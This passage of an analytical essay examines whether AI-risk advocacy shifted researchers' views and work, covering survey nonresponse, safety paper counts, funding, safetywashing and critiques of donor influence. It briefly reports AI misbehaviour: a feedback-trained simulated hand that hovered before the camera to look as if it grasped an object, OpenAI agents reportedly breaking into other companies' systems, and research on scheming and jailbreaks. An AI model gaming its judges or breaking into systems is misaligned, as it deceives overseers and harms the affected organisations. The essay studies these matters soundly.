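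In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute also corrected how it had reported one result. It had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share is different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would say so, they would all put the chance of a majority saying so at zero.

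### People who don't reply

AI Impacts' headline figures describe only the researchers who answered its surveys. In 2023, about 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, but only roughly 15% of the researchers invited had replied, and nobody knows what the rest think.

- If none of them wants it, the share among everyone invited is 105 ÷ 1,000 = 10.5%.
- If all of them want it, the share is (105 + 850) ÷ 1,000 = 95.5%.

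The true share could be anywhere between these limits. For 2024, when 10% of those invited replied and 72% of those who replied were in favour, the limits are even further apart, at about 7% and 97%. Inviting more people would not bring the limits closer together unless a larger proportion replied.

Both extremes are absurd, so a more useful test is how far the 850 researchers who didn't reply would have to differ from those who did to overturn the result. Supporters would be a minority of the 1,000 only if fewer than 395 of the 850 agreed, which is about 46%. That would make them some 24 points less favourable than the researchers who replied.

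The famous 5% median is less secure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. For every 1,000 people invited, 150 responded, and 87 of them gave that answer. The median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than 413 of the 850 who didn't respond, or about 49%, would have answered the same way. That share is only 9 or 10 points lower than the share among respondents.

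The difference is probably not enormous. AI Impacts told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", paid them $50 and sent several reminders. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few of them left when they saw questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's and Oxford's, and got similar response rates.

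The most useful check for response bias is to look at people who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire because of that subject. Together with respondents who had discussed it only a few times, they also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. About 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so even if nearly all the people inclined to agree with AI Impacts took part, they were too few to produce the result.

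AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have made researchers in the field seem more worried.

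Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points out the survey's links with effective altruism and cites people who think apocalyptic scenarios distract from harms like discrimination. In an online discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader suggested raising the response rate by inviting 4,000 people at random and paying them $100 each. An organiser replied that they had tried paying $100 the previous year and that, if anything, fewer people had answered.

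None of these checks measures the views of the 85% who didn't respond, and the check on interest was about extinction rather than safety research. But if even people with no interest in the subject gave the usual answers, it is hard to believe that the non-respondents were 24 points less favourable to safety research. The majority in favour of more safety research is probably real. A gap of 9 or 10 points is much easier to believe, so I would not put much weight on the exact median for catastrophe.

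A survey can be much less accurate when people choose to take part because of its subject, and Kestin and Soares think such self-selection partly explains why their Harvard audience was so much more worried than AI researchers.

### ChatGPT and the letters

If outreach changed researchers' opinions, the changes should appear after the outreach and be larger among the people it reached. The surveys allow only a rough test of the timing.

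The AI Impacts surveys can't measure the effect of the first big campaign, because they began in 2016, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and the first open letter had appeared in 2014 and 2015. Selman's impression that many of his colleagues had changed their minds by 2015 may well be right, but no earlier survey of the same population exists to check it against.

The rise in support for safety research from 49% to 68% is the advocates' best evidence that outreach changed expert opinion. AI Impacts finished collecting answers for its second survey on 3 August 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November and the letters of 2023, so neither can explain the rise. Several attempts to make safety a normal part of computer science came between the two surveys, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Russell's centre at Berkeley and his book. Respondents also rated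 Russell's problem as more important in the second survey, as one would expect if his argument was spreading.

But AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022. People had begun to argue about deepfakes and biased algorithms, and AI Impacts defined safety research so broadly that a researcher worried about these would also have counted as wanting more of it. The respondents had changed too. AI Impacts invites people who have published recently, and by 2022 many of them had entered the field since the first survey, so the average opinion could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

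The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout this period. If advocates persuaded many researchers of anything, it was that safety deserved more attention, not that catastrophe was more likely than they had thought.

The year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a harder test for the advocates. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people signed the pause letter, the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Hinton and Bengio said they had become much more worried. If public warnings by eminent people raise their colleagues' estimates of the danger, those estimates should have risen between the two surveys.

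In 2023, surveyed researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents had in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, that forecast had changed by only one year. Yet researchers became slightly less pessimistic about the result. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Support for more safety research rose by only two percentage points.

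Researchers probably shortened their timelines because they had seen what the new systems could do, which is the reason Hinton and Bengio gave for shortening theirs. The fall in pessimism is harder to explain. Researchers may have found language models easier to control than they had expected, or some may have reacted against warnings they thought were exaggerated. The warnings might even have prevented a larger fall. We can say only that a year of exceptional publicity did not visibly raise the typical researcher's estimate of the risk.

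Estimates then rose a little between October 2023 and December 2024, without any comparable burst of letters. The share of researchers who would feel most optimistic about "much slower" AI progress also rose, from 5% to 9%. But in both years just over a third wanted slower progress, and in 2024 another third wanted faster progress.

The surveys don't settle whether worry is concentrated among people who have met the advocates' arguments. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only similar or somewhat higher estimates of the danger than those who had thought little about them. Field, however, found that the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. People with a first degree from Asia were more worried than average, although most of the outreach took place in the United States and Britain. This is only suggestive, because many of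 them may have moved there later. Even if worry is concentrated among people who have met the arguments, worried people may be more likely to seek those arguments out.

Separating the effect of outreach from the effect of progress in AI would require a comparison group of researchers who watched the same systems improve without hearing the case for existential risk. Such researchers would be almost impossible to find now, because the letters were news all over the world. A panel that recorded what its members read and whom they met would be a partial substitute. AI Impacts randomises the questions that respondents see, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned some researchers to meet advocates and compared them with the rest.

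There is even less evidence about the effect of OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems in summer 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% preferred slower progress. The questions were different, and the sampling error on 103 people is about ten points either way, so the comparison doesn't show whether researchers' opinions had changed.

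### Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers

There seems to be no representative survey of mathematicians, physicists or philosophers on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at AI venues. Some of them may have trained in other fields, but we can't infer the views of number theorists or astronomers from their answers.

Mathematicians have at least begun to ask each other about AI. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers because public discussion had mostly involved Fields medallists, established professors and AI companies. They asked about careers, the job market, the use of AI in research and the long-term health of mathematics. These topics fit the LessWrong poster's description of mathematicians' doom as mostly fear of losing their jobs.

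In October 2026 the Bristol mathematician Mark Hagen published *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, which has a short and a long version. He says it is not meant to be rigorous. People write their answers freely and everyone can read them, which should make for a good discussion but may discourage anyone who is embarrassed to mention extinction. Hagen also asks about people's positions in the profession and the economy, because he suspects these affect what they think.

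The nearest thing to a poll of philosophers is still Chalmers's count of the commentaries on his paper, and most of the contributors were not academic philosophers. There is even less evidence about physicists. To find out whether they are persuading mathematicians, advocates could still put AI Impacts' questions to a random sample of them, but they would be starting after the Fields medallists, the Royal Society letter and OpenAI's proofs had already given mathematicians many reasons to think about AI.

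## Has research itself changed direction?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more safety research, but they can say so without changing what they work on. Any such change should appear in their papers, jobs and grants.

### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to *The state of global AI safety research*, about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, and the yearly number grew by 315%. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports that about 45,000 articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number grew by 312%. In both periods, safety made up about 2% of all AI research.

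ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with minimal adverse side effects. Georgetown analysts labelled some articles by hand, then wrote rules for recognising safety articles from keywords and other clues. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time and used them to train a classifier. Publication year was one of the clues they considered, so the classifier may have exaggerated the growth if it became more likely to label an article as safety research because it was recent.

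This definition covers robustness, explainability and bias, so a study of whether a self-driving car recognises stop signs in the snow would count. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch has more articles than Nvidia in ETO's AI safety tables. But the definition ordinarily leaves out work on indirect harms, such as AI gradually destabilising governments. It also ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which helped to make the field respectable, might not qualify.

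Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition, covering research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Silva used a language model to process the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The sharpest acceleration came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580.

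The share has kept rising. In a similar count of papers at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), safety papers made up 6.1% of the total in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

### Growing fourfold and staying small

By ETO's figures, safety research quadrupled but was still only 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, so safety's share of the total grew less than the amount of safety research did.

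Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI articles in the first year, of which 1,300 are about safety. Five years later they publish 200,000, of which 5,400 are about safety. The number of safety articles has grown by 315%, but their share of all AI articles has risen only from 1.3% to 2.7%. Researchers are publishing 4,100 more safety articles a year and 95,900 more AI articles on other topics, about 23 for every extra safety article.

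ETO's 2% is an average over six years, so it would not show a rise like this one. Both reports give 2%, but their periods overlap by five years, so the match is weak evidence that the share stayed the same. ETO's latest data suggest that it is now a little higher. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, which was 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety would then be a little under 3%, though these figures are rounded.

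At the conferences Silva studied, the change was much larger. The number of accepted papers grew 2.9-fold between 2020 and 2025. If safety's share had stayed the same, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025, but there were 1,282. Research at the leading conferences has clearly shifted toward safety, though about 94% of their papers are still about other topics.

### New work or new labels?

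Silva put ordinary work on robustness and explainability in a separate category, so researchers can't have produced the whole rise by relabelling old work as "safety". Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, so they didn't simply rename their ethics papers either. Safety overtook ethics only in 2025. The two communities are also fairly separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one or the other.

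Some relabelling is still likely. Before ChatGPT, many researchers studied how tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier. Researchers can now use similar methods to make a chatbot ignore its rules, and that work counts as safety research under almost any definition. The work may be useful, but those doing it haven't necessarily changed direction much.

Three subjects account for 72% of Silva's safety papers:

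- Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, has 761 papers.
- Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 422.
- Alignment training, or training a model to behave as intended, has 398.

Companies need all three to sell a reliable chatbot, so a researcher can work on any of them without thinking about extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Another 37 were about agent foundations, the mathematical subject that MIRI promoted.

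Those 28 papers are a poor measure of how much research is motivated by concern about catastrophe. The model gave each paper only one main subject, and a researcher may study the inside of a network to detect scheming. In the count of three conferences, 101 papers, about 4% of the safety papers, came under the same four headings. Researchers also publish much of this work as preprints, reports and forum posts, which neither count includes. Silva, a critic who argues that the field neglects racism, chose a definition of safety that excludes most research on discrimination.

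In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a detectable connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did, or about 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of the connections to organisations, but even allowing for that, most of the growth came from people whom the advocates neither employed nor paid.

An advocate could reasonably call this a success, since ideas that have spread can survive without their original backers. But large language models also gave researchers a major new subject, and the number of articles about them grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. Many researchers would have studied how these models fail even if nobody had warned about extinction.

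Growth by country in ETO's broader count doesn't match the pattern of the outreach. Safety articles from the United States grew by only 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest rate among the ten countries with the most articles. Articles from China grew by 365% and those from India by 1,481%. The United States started from a higher level, which makes fast percentage growth harder. Still, if outreach in America and Britain had caused most of this growth, we would expect articles from those countries to have grown faster.

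### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so by these figures the technical field had doubled and policy, governance and advocacy had grown fivefold.

University groups account for about 130 people in the table of technical organisations, roughly a fifth of the total. The largest technical employer listed is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, with 50 people. Very few people work on the mathematics that MIRI once hoped would attract academics. The table lists three active agent foundations groups, with eight people in total, and Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory and has another eight.

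These numbers are informal. The estimator looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". The historical figures are less reliable, because the method assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. DeepMind therefore appears to have had 30 safety researchers as soon as it was founded in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the estimate for that year was about 50.

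The estimate for 2025 may be too low. Another reader noticed that each new version had raised the numbers for past years, and calculated that the current version might be missing a third to a half of the field. Six hundred people would also have had trouble writing 1,282 conference papers in a year, since most papers have several authors. The authors therefore probably include many professors and students who don't belong to a listed organisation.

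The technical safety workforce grew by about 21% a year, according to the model in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. A reader thought the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety compares less favourably on headcount than on papers. After five years, the safety workforce would be 2.6 times as large at 21% growth and the capabilities workforce 4.5 times as large at 35%, so there would be about 40% fewer safety researchers for each person working on capabilities.

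### What the money was for

After the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy began to support professors directly. In 2017 it gave $2.4 million to researchers in Montreal, including Yoshua Bengio, and about $1.3 million for Percy Liang and his students at Stanford. The next year it started a fellowship for doctoral students in AI. Students can take up a new subject more easily than professors, and may later supervise students of their own.

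In 2023 Open Philanthropy joined the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in funding a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Academics who might ignore a charity concerned with extinction could now apply to the NSF, a funder they already knew. The programme excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at ordinary tasks. Without this sensible condition, almost any improvement in accuracy could have qualified.

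Open Philanthropy's call for technical proposals in February 2025 was larger, at about $40 million. It listed 21 areas of research and asked applicants to start with a 300-word summary, which was much less demanding than the first step in 2015.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, was the most deliberate attempt to attract mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. It offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Its research agenda has sections on computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cryptography, so specialists can look for problems in their own fields, as they can in Levine's list. For example, a complexity theorist might ask whether a judge with limited time can reliably check the claims of a much more powerful system by having two copies of it argue against each other.

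Grants alone may not be enough to draw mathematicians into AI safety if their departments don't regard the work as mathematics. Levine points out that mathematicians have in the past treated cryptography, statistics and numerical analysis as other people's subjects, and hopes they won't do the same with AI safety. A young mathematician who needs a permanent job has good reason to care whether a hiring committee would count the work as mathematics.

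### What it costs to redirect a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside about $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He measured how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists who applied for a topic further from their earlier work were accepting a larger change for a chance at the money, so he could estimate how much money they needed to make that change.

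Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, found that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing direction by 30%. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of even a small change at an extra $1 million a year.

The NSF programme, the 2025 call and the Alignment Project together offered about $80 million. At Myers's price, that would redirect about 20 scientists.

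Advocates should be able to do better than this. Biomedical scientists spend years learning specialised techniques and building laboratories, but a machine learning researcher may be able to switch from studying one property of a model to studying another with the same computers. Doctoral students have even less to give up. Funders can also choose people who would need to change their work by less than 30%.

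Myers's results suggest that funders will mostly attract people who hardly need to change. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that similarity to earlier work affected applications far more than the amount of money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An offer of money for "AI safety" should therefore attract many people who already do something close to it. This helps funders get competent work quickly, but it makes relabelling hard to avoid.

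Myers tested whether winning a grant changed scientists' work by comparing those with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the funder wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants a lasting speciality may have to keep paying, or hope that the first grants produce students and colleagues who stay in the field.

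Evidence from Sweden is less encouraging about the effect of the grants themselves. Scientists who applied for targeted money moved towards the topic more than those who didn't apply, but the winners moved no faster than the losers. Perhaps preparing an application gets people interested, in which case the 2015 programme may have influenced even the teams it turned down. But if scientists apply because they are already moving towards the topic, the programme paid the winners for research they were likely to do anyway.

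Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. But a programme can be worth its money without changing the direction of anyone's research.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

The NSF's condition about ordinary improvements is hard to apply because many safety tests also reward general ability. "Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, measured the overlap.

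They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so they could combine the scores into a single number for each model. They used principal component analysis, which weights the tests so that the models' combined scores differ from one another as much as possible. This number captured about three quarters of the variation in the original scores, and they treated it as a measure of general capability.

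They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. For n models with no ties, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists, ρ is 1. If the top two change places, Σd² is 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value near 0 means that capability tells us almost nothing about the safety ranking.

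Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. These benchmarks included widely used tests of whether a model recognises common falsehoods and whether it can judge what is ethical. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Scores on tests of social bias and of telling users what they want to hear were much less closely linked to capability. More capable models were generally more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

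The first group of tests can still measure something important. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. A correlation between models also doesn't show whether a new technique would improve one of them without making it more capable. But scarce safety money is poorly spent on problems that ordinary commercial progress will solve, which was the main point of "Safetywashing".

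The result also affects how to interpret the paper counts, because about 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated measurements, and some of those papers probably report progress that would have come with the next, larger model.

### Learning from human feedback

Safety research can also make models more capable, and the best-known example began with goals that are hard to write down. A good backflip is difficult to define mathematically, but most people know one when they see it. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted.

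A second program learned to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a reward, and adds them up to get a total R for the clip. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The program predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B if their total rewards are equal, and about an 88% chance if A's total is higher by 2. It adjusts the rewards until they fit people's answers, and the robot learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

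OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. It used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year. Research meant to make AI follow human wishes had helped to produce the most successful AI product so far, which led to an enormous increase in investment and competition.

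Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, so his research had accelerated progress only modestly. He also thought researchers had to get this simple method working before they could study harder problems, such as supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Companies are also unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes their products useless.

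The first of these arguments is hard to check. Companies had a strong incentive to make their models follow instructions, and some simpler methods already worked fairly well. But even a small acceleration may matter to someone who thinks the world has too little time to prepare. The method can also reward behavior that only looks good to the people judging it, a weakness its inventors noticed in 2017 when they were training a simulated hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

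There may also have been a benefit that nobody planned, since ChatGPT, partly a product of safety research, helped to alarm Bengio.

### From universities to AI companies

Advocates wanted talented people to work on safety, and AI companies often had the best jobs. Two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic. Anca Dragan, who worked on the off-switch problem as a Berkeley professor, later took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Sam Bowman started an alignment group at New York University in 2022 but moved to Anthropic, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the group as closed in 2024. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI followed an established pattern.

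The companies now contribute to a good deal of the published research. In the count of safety papers at three conferences, researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. The headcount puts the three companies' technical safety staff at only 85 in total, though several readers thought that figure was too low.

The best argument for joining a company like OpenAI is the access and influence that Tsimerman could expect there. If people who worry about the danger refuse these jobs, companies can also fill them with people who worry less. The move is not always permanent. David Duvenaud took leave from the University of Toronto to lead a team at Anthropic, then returned and worked on gradual disempowerment.

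However, an employee's methods may improve the product, as human feedback did, and the company decides what its staff can publish. A reputation for safety can also help it recruit engineers to make models more capable. Someone who takes a safety job may later move to other work at the company, which is much easier than moving there from a mathematics department.

Universities also lose supervisors when professors join companies. A professor may do more useful research at a company, but usually supervises fewer students there. Training programmes in technical AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the number of technical jobs in the 2025 headcount. Most of these people are early in their careers and need experienced researchers to guide them, but employers say such researchers are what they lack most.

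## Have funders and advocates had too much influence?

A young researcher can take a course in AI alignment, win a fellowship and get a first job at a non-profit, all funded by the same few donors. Some social scientists think this field-building has let a small group decide what researchers study and what counts as evidence.

### How a community forms

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept running into a close-knit group of people at AI events, all interested in effective altruism and the distant future. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding people with these interests through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton decided to study them, and started by looking at who the fund supported.

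In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four of the group's activities: running web forums and giving career advice, making forecasts about AI, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that Ahmed and colleagues observed how the group behaved, largely online. This method can show how a community works, but it can't measure how many scientists the community has persuaded.

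The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for a group of researchers' habits of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. She found that particle physicists spend much of their time studying how their detectors could mislead them, while molecular biologists whose experiments fail are more likely to vary the procedure and try again. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so people in AI safety have relied more than most scientists on thought experiments, probability estimates and long arguments in forums. Ahmed and colleagues think the group's moral convictions are closely connected to these methods, and that outsiders need to understand both to judge its claims.

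They begin with an imaginary undergraduate interested in the ethics of AI, who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed says other students have read the same few books, which she lists, and have set up campus groups and asked universities for courses on alignment. She has also met people wearing things like effective altruism T-shirts who say they don't agree with all the ideas but really like the community.

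It is hard to know how campus groups affect their members' opinions, because students who already worry about AI are the most likely to join. Prizes, summer camps and widely read books are not sinister in themselves, and mathematicians have them too. But members of a group like this can easily mistake agreement among friends for evidence, particularly when they can't test their predictions for years.

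### A few donors

Some of the Future Fund's grants paid for "course buyouts", which let computer science professors skip a term's teaching to do research. In another podcast, Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed says professors saw the buyouts as ordinary grants and didn't look into the ideas behind them. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in 2022.

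That left the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of the training of alignment researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has hired people from both the AI companies and the grantmakers.

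Donors can influence a field by making one subject easier to work on than another, without telling anyone what to conclude. Many students have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a network's internal calculations. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety calls this "misguided" and blames the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more lighthearted explanation, citing free pizza as well as students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to give grants to.

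Students may also have chosen the subject because it is interesting and companies want people who can do it. Hendrycks's complaint does show that people inside the field disagree about where the money should go. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more disagreement on major questions than an outsider might expect. The interviewer asked the experts to give their own views rather than defer to others, so they may have been more independent in the interviews than they are at work.

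If a few donors choose the research questions, their beliefs matter. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a harsh account of those beliefs. They trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these aim to re-engineer human beings or settle space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

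Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say that racism, contempt for disabled people and other prejudices from that tradition remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They also argue that the language of "safety" helps those people avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks.

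An argument with objectionable origins can still be correct. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and invented some of the basic methods of statistics, which scientists still use. Someone who doesn't want to colonise space can also worry about a machine that resists shutdown. Torres spent ten years in the movement and is well placed to describe it, but told Hendrix that many employees of AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know about them.

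Torres's point about the meaning of "existential catastrophe" is harder to dismiss. Some longtermist writers use the term even for a future in which humanity survives but never becomes something much greater, and they count whatever descendants replace our species as "humanity". A scientist who signs a statement against extinction probably means that people shouldn't die, and may not know that some advocates mean more. Donors and recruiters should say which future they are trying to protect.

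The usual reply to concerns about money is that new fields often start with a few patrons. Bioethics and AI both did. Ahmed mentions the mathematician John McCarthy, who claimed to have coined the term "artificial intelligence" while seeking money from the Rockefeller Foundation. She tells the story to show that AI was a hype term from the beginning, but it is also an example of how a few funders can start a field that later far outgrows them.

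AI safety now has other sources of support, including the British government, and most of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count had no detectable link to the advocates' organisations or funders. But Ahmed treats the National Science Foundation's safety programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, as an example of the donors' influence. Donors close to effective altruism have also paid critics, such as Thorstad at Oxford, though this doesn't give outsiders a say in how the rest of the money is spent. The criticism was probably most accurate before about 2023, but it still applies to work on the most extreme dangers, which has fewer other sources of money.

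### Research without referees

Journals and conferences normally ask other specialists to check a paper before they accept it. Ahmed told Overthink that people in AI safety often skip this step, instead posting research on forums and building on one another's posts very quickly, because they think the matter is urgent. Policymakers and journalists may then treat the conclusions as established science.

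David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. The first answer is worrying for anyone who hopes to influence other scientists. Moderators of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective site connected to LessWrong, say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify for membership. They suggest earning members' trust by posting plenty of good work on LessWrong.

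Outsiders have criticized the resulting research. Researchers who study language processing say that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Another group compared research on "scheming" (an AI system secretly working against its users) to attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Those scientists wanted to believe that the apes were talking, and read too much into their behavior. These critics warn that a small, overlapping set of authors, many of whom already expected dangerous AI, may be making the same mistake. The group wants better evidence because it takes scheming seriously.

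Much safety work now passes peer review, but very few of the conference papers that Silva counted were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities or similar topics. Pointing to peer review therefore answers critics well on interpretability, but much less well on the claims about catastrophe that they most want checked.

Peer review in computer science is slow and not very reliable. Overworked reviewers have handed papers to ChatGPT, a practice ICML's organisers have condemned. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. Most machine learning researchers post their papers online before peer review. Forum readers sometimes catch errors quickly, as one did with MIRI's paper on probability and truth, while a journal's referees missed the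 gap in Critch's proof.

The critics have also had trouble with peer reviewers. Ahmed and colleagues' paper and *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. They told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the contributions too negative or too general. They therefore read those reviews, had the contributors review one another's papers and tried to make the process "supportive".

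So each side thought the mainstream venues were unfair or too slow, and set up a friendlier place to publish. This doesn't make either side wrong, but readers have equal reason to be wary of a paper on scheming that only safety researchers have reviewed and a paper on the safety community that only its critics have reviewed.

### Attention to present harms

AI systems already harm people. Employers can use hiring software trained on the CVs of mostly white men, and police have arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error. Many researchers who work on these problems think that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

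The June 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a rather uniform group of company executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected to critics who want to dismiss the question of extinction or leave it for the distant future.

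The argument about a race doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Chalmers's audience at West Point reasoned in much the same way. But people who warn about extinction have also called for regulation, including pauses, audits and a ban.

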